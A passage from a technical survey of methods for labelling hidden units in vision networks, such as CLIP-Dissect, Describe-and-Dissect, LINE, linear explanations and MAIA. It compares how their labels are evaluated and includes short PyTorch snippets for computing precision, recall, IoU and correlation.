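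CLIP-Dissect can name a concept that is missing from the probing dataset. Using CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds, it found the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. It labelled two heron units correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. As a result, a user can't always confirm a correct label by looking at the exemplars.

Oikarinen and Weng had two people judge labels for 500 random hidden units in two ResNets. Counting a partial match as half a point, the labels scored 65.5% on average. In a larger online study, people rated the labels 3.57 out of 5, compared with 2.61 for random words. The labels usually fitted the 0.1% of images that activated a unit most, but were often only loosely related to images further down the top 1% or 5%.

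The method's biggest advantage is speed. It labelled 3,904 units across five layers of ResNet-50 in 3 minutes 50 seconds on one graphics card. MILAN took 55 minutes, and Network Dissection took over four hours.

### Writing and testing new labels

A single word is often too simple for a hidden unit. Bai and colleagues developed Describe-and-Dissect to write longer labels without training a captioner:

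1. Crop the most active regions from the unit's exemplars and add the crops to the probing dataset.
2. Take the images and crops with the highest mean activations and caption each one with BLIP, an existing captioning model.
3. Give the captions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and request five labels that summarise what most of them have in common.
4. Generate ten pictures of each label with Stable Diffusion and query the unit with all 50.
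5. Choose the label whose pictures activate the unit strongly and resemble its exemplars.

Finally, the method ranks all 50 pictures by activation and scores each label using the squared ranks of its top five pictures. It then multiplies each score by the average CLIP similarity between that label's pictures and the exemplars.

Bai and colleagues tested the labels in the human study described in the previous section, which collected 3,000 ratings for 1,000 units. Describe-and-Dissect scored highest on both networks:

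| Network | CLIP-Dissect, mean rating | Describe-and-Dissect, mean rating | CLIP-Dissect, chosen as best | Describe-and-Dissect, chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.67 | 4.15 | 23% | 51% |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 3.52 | 4.14 | 19% | 55% |

The raters saw the ten exemplars that Describe-and-Dissect had selected, which gave that method some advantage. The study also measured only how well a label fits the strongest responses.

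Most of the improvement seems to come from the captions and the language model. In a separate test on 200 units, the first of GPT's five labels averaged 3.84, and using generated pictures to choose among the five raised the average to 3.97. The pictures made no difference in layer 1, perhaps because the five labels were too similar.

Describe-and-Dissect writes its candidates all at once, so the test with generated pictures can't help if none of the five is right. LINE, the iterative method described earlier, uses the results of each test to propose the next label. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared it with older methods on 100 units from each of six networks: four ResNets and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and DINOv3. The table shows how often, on average, pictures generated from the labels beat control images, the same test as before:

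| Method | Four ResNets | Two vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 95% | 94% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 89% | 75% |
| INVERT, which matches units to dataset labels | 84% | 78% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 83% | Affected by a software bug |

LINE's lead is much larger on the transformers. Part of its advantage arises because the test uses the same image generator as LINE. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

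The language model wrote the final label for only 25% of units on average. The rest kept one of the ImageNet class names that LINE starts with. The starting list therefore matters. LINE failed to find "graduation attire" for one unit, apparently because none of the initial classes led towards it. Running more rounds can help, with results improving until about round 15, but each round is slow because generating pictures takes 88% of the computing time.

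Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked some finished labels by editing photos. Removing a volcano from one picture and a steam train from another reduced the activations of the units with those labels to almost zero. Some other edits failed, as MAIA's sometimes did.

### Predicting all of a unit's activations

CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect and LINE all favour labels that explain a unit's strongest responses. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect on the network those responses account for. They switched off each unit in ResNet-50 and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, changed on each ImageNet validation image. On average, a unit's top 15 images accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top half for 77%. Each of the top 15 images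 matters about nine times as much as an average image, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total.

Their solution is to describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$\hat a(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains concept $c_i$. Suppose a unit's description is "6 × snow + 2 × dog". The predicted activation is 5.4 for a ski slope with a 0.9 probability of snow and no dog, and 1.8 for an indoor photo with a 0.9 probability of a dog and no snow. Unit 136 in layer 4 of their ResNet-50 behaves somewhat like this. Its strongest responses are to snow and skiing, and its weaker ones are to dogs and similar animals. CLIP-Dissect, MILAN and Network Dissection all missed the dogs.

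The probabilities come from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that scores each concept separately. In CLIP-Dissect, the probabilities have to add up to 1, so in a photo that contains both a dog and snow, a higher probability for "dog" would mean a lower one for "snow". Oikarinen and Weng first adjust SigLIP's outputs to match ImageNet's labels. They then use a regression that favours small weights to identify promising concepts. A greedy search adds one concept at a time from the ten with the highest weights, and stops at ten concepts or when another would barely improve the predictions.

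For each unit, this method fits a few new weights to the unit's activations, and it needs no human descriptions of units. It takes about four seconds per unit, plus half an hour to run SigLIP once on the probing dataset.

#### Activation simulation

A description in this form makes predictions that anyone can check. Oikarinen and Weng set aside 20% of the images and used a different SigLIP model to estimate which concepts they contained. They then calculated the predicted activations and their correlation with the real ones. A one-word label counts as a sum with one term. The table shows the averages for each network's second-to-last layer:

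| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Linear explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18, Places365 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| ViT-L/32, ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Linear explanations about double the correlation or more, but they can use up to ten concepts, which the method chooses to predict activations. Even so, an explanation with a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation.

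A harder test is to replace the unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measure how much the network's loss changes. A perfect description scores 1, and using the unit's mean activation for every image scores 0. On ResNet-50, linear explanations averaged 0.07 and CLIP-Dissect 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng suspect the main problem is that many units may have no simple explanation.

### Learning from images that don't activate the unit

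In the worked example, the empty lawn was good evidence against "grass", but CLIP-Dissect gave it a weight of zero. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) uses such images. For each of a unit's top 30 images, it finds the image that CLIP rates most similar among those that activate the unit less than average. If a top image shows a cat in a cardboard box, its contrasting image might show a cat on a floor.

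The method then removes from the exemplar's embedding $e^+$ what it has in common with the contrasting image's embedding $e^-$:

$$v = e^+ - \gamma\,(e^+ \cdot e^-)\,e^-.$$

In a much simpler embedding, with one number for boxes and one for cats, the exemplar might be $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the contrasting image $(0, 1)$. The exemplar alone would be labelled "cat". The result is $(0.6, 0)$ with $\gamma = 1$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$ with $\gamma = 0.5$, both of which are closer to "box". The method adds up the results for all 30 pairs, giving more weight to exemplars with higher activations, and picks the label whose embedding is most similar to the total.

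Contrasting images can also improve the list of labels. Bouanani and colleagues showed a vision-language model nine exemplars and nine contrasting images, and asked for concepts that appear only in the exemplars. They added these labels to a list of ImageNet class names and ran several methods with and without them, including SemanticLens, on which theirs builds. The scores are the unit's average activation on pictures generated from its label, as a percentage of its highest activation in the probing dataset:

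| Method | ResNet-50, class names only | ResNet-50, with new labels | ResNet-101, class names only | ResNet-101, with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens | 28.2 | 34.1 | 35.3 | 39.8 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 38.9 | 36.2 | 40.3 |
| Linear explanations | 31.0 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.9 |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 34.4 | 41.2 | 37.1 | 41.7 |

Improving the candidate labels helps more than improving how a method chooses among them. CLIP-Dissect with the new labels scores higher than Contrastive Semantic Projection without them. The standard errors are about two points, so the differences between methods on a single network are uncertain. However, when the candidates are class names alone, Contrastive Semantic Projection's lead is statistically significant across all four models tested, including two sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP's activations. Linear explanations did best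 at predicting activations across the whole range. All these results come from the 200 units with the highest average activation in each model, so they may not hold for less active units.

The method works well when an object nearly always appears with something else. For example, the exemplars for one autoencoder feature almost all showed spiders, and the other methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". The contrasting images showed spiders and insects without webs, which led the projection to the correct label, "spider web".

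The subtraction can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, the contrasting images showed other animals in similar places. Subtracting them removed most of the information about animals from the embedding, and the resulting label was "elephant tree", a plant. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 gave "African elephant".

### Rejecting weak labels

Most labelling methods return a label for every unit, even one that responds to nothing in particular. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, try to leave such units out and discard labels that fail a test:

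1. **Select.** Divide the 99th percentile of the unit's activations by their median, and keep the unit only if the ratio is above 10.
2. **Hypothesize.** Crop the active regions of its top 20 images, group similar crops, and use CLIP to choose two labels from a list for each group.
3. **Verify.** Generate pictures of each label, and calculate the share that activate the unit more than 99% of the probing dataset does. Discard labels with a share below the average.

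Grouping the crops lets a polysemantic unit have several labels if its top 20 images show more than one concept. In the last step, one ResNet-18 unit had two candidate labels that both seemed to fit its exemplars. Pictures of a "curly dense coat" passed the threshold 98% of the time, but those of "small round beards" only 26%.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on the second-to-last layers of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. On ResNet-50, an average of 86% of generated pictures passed the threshold, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. The comparison is unfair because the 86% excludes labels that had already scored poorly on the same measure. For example, if four labels have pass rates of 20%, 50%, 80% and 90%, their average is 60%, and discarding the two labels below that average raises it to 85% without improving any label.

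Without the verification step, the method scored 73%, so discarding labels accounts for nearly half of its lead. The first step may account for some of the rest, since it removes units that are hard to label. The method is still useful when no label is better than a wrong one, but users should report how many units and labels it rejected.

### What the borrowed models bring with them

Like MAIA, these "training-free" methods all depend on models that other people trained:

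| Method | Source of the words | Borrowed models |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | A list supplied by the user | CLIP |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Captions summarised by a language model | BLIP, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Stable Diffusion, CLIP |
| Linear explanations | Class names, Broden labels and 6,800 nouns | SigLIP |
| LINE | ImageNet class names and a language model | Llama 3.1 8B, Stable Diffusion XL |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | Class names and a vision-language model | CLIP, InternVL3 |
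| Select, Hypothesize and Verify | A list supplied by the user | CLIP, Stable Diffusion |

Users can replace any of these models with a newer one, which may improve the labels without new annotations. But the same unit may then get a different label, so users should also record the version of every model used for labelling.

#### Colours and textures

Early layers often respond to simple patterns, while CLIP tends to recognise objects and scenes. In the first layer of ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled a unit that probably detects stripes as "zebra" and one that probably detects blue as "underwater". MILAN's human annotators made the same mistake with the second unit. CLIP-Dissect also missed a unit that responds to white backgrounds. It compares whole images without using the activation map, so it has no information about which part of an image activated the unit.

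Adding "stripes" to the word list may not help if CLIP still scores "zebra" as a better match for the exemplars. Querying the unit with a striped shirt and a zebra edited to plain grey would show whether it responds to stripes or to zebras.

#### Medical images

Bouanani and colleagues tried their method on a model for diagnosing skin lesions. Their usual vision-language models wrote generic, non-medical labels, so they used GPT-5.2 instead, along with versions of CLIP trained on skin images. They had no suitable image generator, so they could only test how well each label predicted activations.

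Skin images look so alike that the exemplars and contrasting images had an average similarity of 0.96, and full projection removed much of the useful information. With contrastive labels and $\gamma = 0.5$, the correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.23 for CLIP-Dissect, a difference about as large as the standard error. Projection gave one unit a better label, "longitudinal nail streaks", where several other methods gave "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the photo was taken. No dermatologist checked whether the labels were medically useful.

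#### Satellite images

Ji and colleagues found that pictures generated for labels such as land types looked very different from real satellite photos. Their method's pass rate was 84% on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and 75% on one trained on the satellite collection EuroSAT. CLIP-Dissect's pass rate was 57% on the first network and 43% on the second.

Bai and colleagues labelled the units of a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT and found that 42% of the units in layer 4 had labels about fishing. Switching off all the fishing units didn't change the accuracy for any class. Another 30% had labels about pink or purple, and switching those off reduced the average accuracy from 95% to 24%. They conclude that the fishing units are irrelevant to the task and that the network relies on spurious colour cues.

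The experiment shows that the network needs the second group of units, but not that they detect pink or purple. The first group may not detect fishing either. If many of these units output zero for every image, their "exemplars" are just an arbitrary set of tied images, which would explain why so many share a label. A user can check for this before labelling by counting the units whose activations never vary:

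```python
print((pooled.std(dim=0) == 0).sum())
```

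## How queried and trained descriptions compare

Running several of these methods on unit 122 will probably produce different labels. The published scores don't show which is best, because each group used its own measure. Some measures give high scores to labels that are clearly too broad or too narrow, so it helps to understand the measures before judging the claim that MAIA describes units better than MILAN.

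### Precision, recall and overlap

To score a label, a researcher needs to know how strongly each image in a dataset activates the unit and whether the label fits the image. Researchers often count the unit as active only on its highest activations, such as the top 1%. Recall is then the share of activating images that fit the label, and precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit. Some papers swap these two names.

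*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that is active only on pets. The dataset has six photos: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall, but its precision is low because half of the animals don't activate the unit. "Dog" leaves out the cat, which lowers its recall, though its precision is perfect. Network Dissection computes IoU over pixels, but it can also be computed over whole images, and only "pet" gets a perfect score. The F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$ for precision $P$ and recall $R$, always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

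These measures need a cut-off for "active", so they ignore differences among the weaker responses. Correlation uses every activation:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c},$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the label fits the image and 0 if it doesn't. The bars are averages and the $\sigma$s are standard deviations.

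If the dataset has class labels, a user can compute all four scores from the pooled activations saved earlier. This code tests the label "violin", which is class 889 in ImageNet:

```python
a = pooled[:, 122]
fits = torch.tensor(data.targets) == 889
active = a > torch.quantile(a, 0.99)

both = (active & fits).sum()
print("recall", (both / active.sum()).item())
print("precision", (both / fits.sum()).item())
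print("IoU", (both / (active | fits).sum()).item())
print("correlation",
      torch.corrcoef(torch.stack([a, fits.float()]))[0, 1].item())
```

The choice of cut-off can limit recall, a problem that correlation avoids. The top 1% of 50,000 photos is 500, but only 50 show violins according to the class labels, so even a perfect violin unit would have a recall of at most 0.1.

### Measures that miss a bad label

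Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on ImageNet's 50 violin photos and 0 on the other 49,950. The label "violin" would get a perfect score of 1 on every measure in the table below. "Violin on a stand" is too narrow because it fits only 25 of the 50 violin photos, and "violin or cello" is too broad because it fits 100 photos.

The last two columns show how the same measures performed when Oikarinen and colleagues tested them on real units in vision and language models. They started with a correct label for each unit and made it worse in two ways. In the missing labels test, they randomly removed half of the images that the label fitted. In the extra labels test, they added random images to double the number. The percentages show how often the score fell noticeably, as it should.

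| Measure | Too narrow | Too broad | Fell in missing labels test | Fell in extra labels test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 46% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 24% | 70% |
| Mean difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 60% | 99% |
| Win rate | 0.9997 | 0.75 | 53% | 100% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% |

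Accuracy is the share of all images for which the label and the unit agree. The mean difference is the unit's average activation on images that fit the label minus its average on the rest. The win rate is how often an image that fits the label activates the unit more than one that doesn't, with ties counting half.

"Violin on a stand" leaves out 25 violins, but this barely changes the mean difference because those violins are averaged with almost 50,000 other photos. The win rate has the same problem. If the unit responded to a tenth of all images instead of a thousandth, leaving out half of those images would affect both scores much more. Oikarinen and colleagues found that rare concepts explain most of the failures.

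They tested 18 measures and required the score to fall for more than 90% of units in every test, including a version with idealised units. Only correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC passed. AUPRC is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at different cut-offs. Correlation passed only with a fair sample of images, and failed the extra labels test when half the sample came from the unit's highest activations and half was random.

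Oikarinen and colleagues then used output units, whose correct labels they knew, to test how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Correlation scored highest at 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The mean difference scored 0.70 and recall scored 0.67.

Most of the results in earlier sections come from measures that fail one of the tests:

| Result | Measure | Mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
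| Ratings of CLIP-Dissect's and Describe-and-Dissect's labels | Close to recall | Label too broad |
| LINE's success against control images | Win rate | Label too narrow |
| MAIA's score on generated images | Close to mean difference | Label too narrow |
| Network Dissection's score | IoU | Passes both tests |
| Linear explanations' score | Correlation | Passes both tests |

Oikarinen and Weng had three people rate each CLIP-Dissect label next to the ten images that most strongly activated the unit. If all ten show dogs, the raters can't see that the unit doesn't respond to cats, so they have little reason to reject the label "animal".

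MILAN's main score doesn't fit in this table because it measures how similar a description is to one a person wrote. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this assumes each unit has a single correct description, a poor assumption for polysemantic units or those that respond to patterns that are hard to put into words.

Tests with generated images are especially likely to miss labels that are too narrow. A researcher knows which pictures were generated from the label, but some of the control images may also fit it. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest estimating precision with generated images and recall with real ones, then combining the two. After testing a label with edited pictures, a researcher should also check what share of the unit's highest-ranked images it covers.

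### How MAIA's developers tested it

Rott Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA with MILAN on 100 random units from each of three networks: ResNet-152, the vision transformer DINO, and CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder. An appendix adds CLIP-Dissect. People using MAIA's tools labelled a quarter of the units. The test has four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a label and writes seven prompts for images that should activate the unit strongly, and seven for unrelated images. For "intricate masks", these might include a Venetian mask and a red bus.
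2. The researchers combine the prompts for MAIA's, MILAN's and the human label into a pool of 42.
3. For each label, another copy of GPT-4 picks the seven prompts from the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it worst.
4. DALL-E 3 generates the pictures, and the researchers average the unit's activations on each group. The first group is called positive and the second neutral.

The shared pool makes this test better than a plain mean difference. Suppose a unit responds to trains and dogs, and one method labels it "trains". If another method found the dogs, the pool contains dog prompts, and GPT-4 may choose them as neutral images for "trains". If it does, the neutral average rises, which shows that the label is incomplete. If every method missed the dogs, the pool probably has no dog prompts and the test can't detect the mistake.

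CLIP-Dissect's labels didn't contribute any prompts. This could hurt a correct label that no other method proposed, since the pool may have no suitable pictures for it. It could also help a vague label. For example, "animal" would match prompts written for another method's more precise label, "dogs with collars", and score well as a result.

The test also relies on generated pictures activating units as real photos do. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, checked this for 50 output classes in each of four ImageNet classifiers, using a different image generator. The generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photos of the same class. Hidden units may be more sensitive than output units to textures or other details that a generator gets wrong.

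### Results on real units

A larger difference between positive and neutral images means that the label predicts the unit's responses better. These are the averages from the 2025 revision of the MAIA paper:

| Network | Images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | Positive | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| | Neutral | 1.42 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| | **Difference** | **1.57** | **2.23** | **2.17** | **2.81** |
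| DINO | Positive | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| | Neutral | −0.32 | −0.20 | 0.54 | −0.23 |
| | **Difference** | **1.35** | **0.64** | **1.39** | **2.20** |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Positive | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| | Neutral | 1.74 | 1.55 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| | **Difference** | **1.05** | **1.81** | **1.66** | **1.40** |

MAIA beats MILAN on all three networks, but CLIP-Dissect does slightly better than MAIA on two of them. The paper gives no margins of error for these averages, and the gap of 0.06 on ResNet-152 is probably too small to be meaningful.

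MAIA's average for neutral images on DINO appears to be a mistake. Weighting the paper's per-layer results by the number of units gives −0.22 instead of 0.54. The difference between MAIA's positive and neutral averages would then be 2.15, clearly larger than for MILAN or CLIP-Dissect. The human averages for DINO also don't match their per-layer results, which give about 2.75 for positive images and −0.55 for neutral ones, so people may have done considerably better than the table suggests.

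Much of MAIA's lead on DINO comes from 25 units in one layer, MLP 9, where its difference is 7.12, compared with 4.65 for MILAN and 1.64 for CLIP-Dissect. Without that layer, MAIA is still ahead, but the differences shrink to 0.49 for MAIA, 0.25 for MILAN and 0.34 for CLIP-Dissect.

On ResNet-152, the last stage accounts for almost all of MAIA's lead over MILAN:

| Part of ResNet-152 | Units | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | People |
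|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10 | 3.85 | 3.99 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Layer 1 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Layer 2 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Layer 3 | 25 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 2.01 |
| Layer 4 | 30 | 3.37 | 5.49 | 5.36 | 5.90 |

For a unit like 122 in layer 4, MAIA and CLIP-Dissect both seem clearly better than MILAN. In layers 1 and 2, none of the labels predict the activations well, not even those written by people, although the human results there cover only about nine units.

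Raw averages give more weight to units with a wide range of activations, so Rott Shaham and colleagues repeated the analysis after dividing each unit's activations by their 95th percentile. MAIA then scored slightly higher than CLIP-Dissect, by 0.85 to 0.80 on ResNet-152 and 1.14 to 1.12 on CLIP. MILAN scored 0.68 and 0.76 on the same two models. The paper doesn't report normalised results for DINO, whose activations can be negative.

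In the normalised comparison, people did much better than MAIA on ResNet-152, scoring 1.71, but worse on CLIP, scoring 0.65. However, the human averages cover only about 25 units per network, while the other averages cover 100. In the test of MAIA's tools described earlier, which used the same units as the human averages, MAIA with Stable Diffusion had a raw difference of 2.23 on ResNet-152 and 1.87 on CLIP, compared with 2.81 and 1.40 for people. This supports the paper's claim that MAIA is often about as good as experts, though not on every network.

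### Units with a known answer

The synthetic units described earlier allow a more direct comparison because their correct labels are known. Rott Shaham and colleagues made 85 of these units, using concepts from the human descriptions that MILAN was trained on. Judges recruited online saw a unit's correct label and two descriptions, and chose the better match. For a unit that detects tails, one description might be "fluffy and textured animal tails" and the other "circular objects and animals".

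| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| MAIA against MILAN | Judges preferred MAIA in 73% of trials |
| MAIA against people | Judges preferred MAIA in 53% of trials |
| People against MILAN | Judges preferred people in 83% of trials |

This is good evidence that MAIA describes simple, clearly defined units better than MILAN does. MILAN should have had some advantage because it was trained on descriptions of similar concepts. MAIA had an advantage too, because it was instructed to join unrelated concepts with "OR", and some of the synthetic units combine concepts this way.

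The paper gives margins of error of 0.1 percentage points or less, which are far too small. Ten judges compared each pair, so there were about 850 trials for all 85 units and about 210 for the quarter that people labelled. Even if every trial were independent, the margins would be about 3 and 7 points. The 53% result is therefore consistent with no difference between MAIA and people.

Real units can also be much harder to describe than synthetic ones. The synthetic units depend on an object detector, so they can't represent units that respond to edges or to the spoke-like pattern shared by flowers and bicycle wheels.

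### Whether a description helps people predict activations

Another experiment tested descriptions on real photos. Participants read a description of a unit and saw four groups of four photos from ImageNet's validation set. One group activated the unit strongly and the others were random. They had to pick the group that activated the unit, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | People |
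|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

MAIA's descriptions were more useful than MILAN's for all three networks, and human descriptions were the most useful. The experiment covered 25 units per network, with ten participants for each task. The margins of error are about 5 or 6 points, so the difference between MAIA and MILAN on CLIP is uncertain.

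This result doesn't depend on an image generator, so it is a useful check on the earlier scores. But the test is fairly easy, because the other photos are random and someone who reads "animal" will often find the one set that shows dogs. The test would need sets with cats and horses to distinguish "dog" from "animal". The photos also come from the same collection as MAIA's exemplars, so the experiment doesn't test whether the descriptions apply to unfamiliar images. The experiment didn't include CLIP-Dissect.

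### Removing spurious features

Rott Shaham and colleagues also ran the dog-breed experiment with other ways of choosing the units. For MILAN, they picked units by hand whose descriptions mentioned dogs and not backgrounds. They repeated this with GPT-4V, the model behind MAIA, describing a fixed set of exemplars without running any experiments. The table shows accuracy on test images with scrambled breeds and backgrounds:

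| How the researchers chose the units | Units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All units, original classifier | 512 | 73.1% |
| The best 22 according to a regression | 22 | 75.7% |
| MILAN's descriptions | 23 | 78.6% |
| GPT-4V's descriptions of fixed exemplars | 23 | 69.0% |
| MAIA's experiments | 22 | 83.7% |
| The best 22 according to a regression on balanced photos | 22 | 86.5% |

GPT-4V did worse than MILAN when it only looked at exemplars, and much better when it could run experiments as part of MAIA. Experiments can determine whether a neuron responds to a breed or to a background that always appears with it in the exemplars, which even a perfect description of the exemplars can't do.

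The comparison still gives MAIA an advantage besides its tools, because it was asked to judge each unit's reliability directly. The other two methods only produced descriptions, and a person had to decide what those implied. The experiment also covers just 50 units in one small network, and random sets of 22 units varied in accuracy by about 5 points.

The regression in the last row may be a simpler solution for some users. It beat MAIA with only 320 photos balanced across breeds and backgrounds, without describing any units. MAIA is more useful when nobody has such photos or knows which features are spurious.

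### A comparison by another group

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested MAIA and several other methods on two vision networks. They measured the correlation between a unit's activations and people's judgements of whether a label fits each image, so their test passes both sanity checks.

The researchers checked only a sample of images for each label because having three people check every image would have cost about $600 per label. A concept that appears in 50 of 50,000 photos would appear only 0.3 times on average in a random sample of 300. The researchers therefore mostly chose images that activated the unit strongly and that SigLIP scored as a good match for the label, then weighted each image to correct for the uneven sampling. This method needed about 30 times fewer images for the same accuracy.

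The raters were wrong about 13% of the time, which is enough that wrong marks can far outnumber correct ones. One person with this error rate checking all 50,000 photos for violins would correctly mark about 44 and wrongly mark about 6,500. A majority vote of three people would still wrongly mark about 2,300.

The researchers reduced this problem by taking into account how rare a concept is. Suppose 1% of images fit a label. If two of three raters say that an image fits, the probability that they are right is

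$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.87^2 \times 0.13}{0.01 \times 0.87^2 \times 0.13 + 0.99 \times 0.13^2 \times 0.87} \approx 0.06.$$

If all three agree, the probability rises to about 0.75. Using these probabilities instead of a simple vote cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. Together, the two changes reduced the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720.

Linear explanations did best overall, ahead of Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA. This measure suits linear explanations because they use several concepts to predict a unit's whole range of activations, while MAIA is instructed to find only what activates the unit most. Oikarinen and Weng, who co-wrote the study, also developed linear explanations.

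MAIA's evaluation isn't independent either. Four of its authors also worked on MILAN, and Rott Shaham and colleagues describe MILAN as their own earlier work. They had no obvious reason to run MILAN badly, but the paper mainly compares MAIA with a method they were trying to improve on. CLIP-Dissect, the stronger competitor on two of the three networks, appears only in the appendix.

### What made the difference

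MAIA differs from MILAN in at least three ways. It runs experiments, uses a much more capable model, and doesn't need a describer trained on human annotations. Any of these could explain its higher scores.

The experiments clearly help in some cases. The dog-breed results are the best evidence, because GPT-4V had the exemplars with or without the experiments. The test of MAIA's tools also suggests that experiments help on CLIP, but on ResNet-152, MAIA did almost as well with exemplars alone.

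Experiments aren't always necessary. CLIP-Dissect only matches words to existing images, but it did about as well as MAIA on ResNet-152 and CLIP. It did badly on DINO, where even MILAN scored higher, so the best method may depend on the network.

More capable models also seem to matter. Describe-and-Dissect, which uses existing models, got much better ratings than MILAN, and most of its improvement came before the step that tests generated pictures. Bai and colleagues also measured how close in meaning each label was to the correct class name for the output units of a ResNet-50, where Describe-and-Dissect averaged 0.46 and MILAN 0.28.

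Training a describer on human annotations may still be worthwhile. MILAN's captioner dates from 2022, and a fair test would compare a current vision-language model with and without training on the same annotations. DeViL came closest by training a newer captioner on MILAN's data, but its small improvement was in similarity to human descriptions, which is weak evidence of how well the descriptions predict activations. Rott Shaham and colleagues also suggest combining the approaches by using MILAN's descriptions as a starting point for MAIA's experiments.

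### Choosing a method

Cost and repeatability matter as well as accuracy. An agent's answer can change from run to run because both the language model and the image generator involve randomness.

Relying on a company's hosted model makes the labels even harder to reproduce. According to Li and colleagues, MAIA's original code used a preview version of GPT-4V. If a company withdraws a model, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. Local models, like those in *AnyBottle*, avoid this problem if the user keeps the weights. In either case, it helps to save the prompts, images and activations, and to run the agent at least twice on a few units to see how much its labels vary.

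| | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA and similar agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 55 minutes for 3,904 units, after about $4,900 of annotation for the original training | About 4 minutes for 3,904 units | Roughly $1 and an hour per unit at SAIA's prices |
| Coverage | Every unit, but based on its top 15 images | Every unit, but limited to a list of words | Usually a sample of units, with no fixed vocabulary |
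| New domains | Often performs poorly outside ordinary photos | Needs a version of CLIP that works on the new images | Needs a vision-language model and an image generator that work in the new domain |
| Repeatability | Good with the same model, settings and exemplars | Good with the same CLIP model, images and words | Labels can vary between runs, and hosted models may disappear |
| Kind of evidence | A description of what the exemplars show | A match between activations and words on existing images | The unit's responses to images made to test a label |
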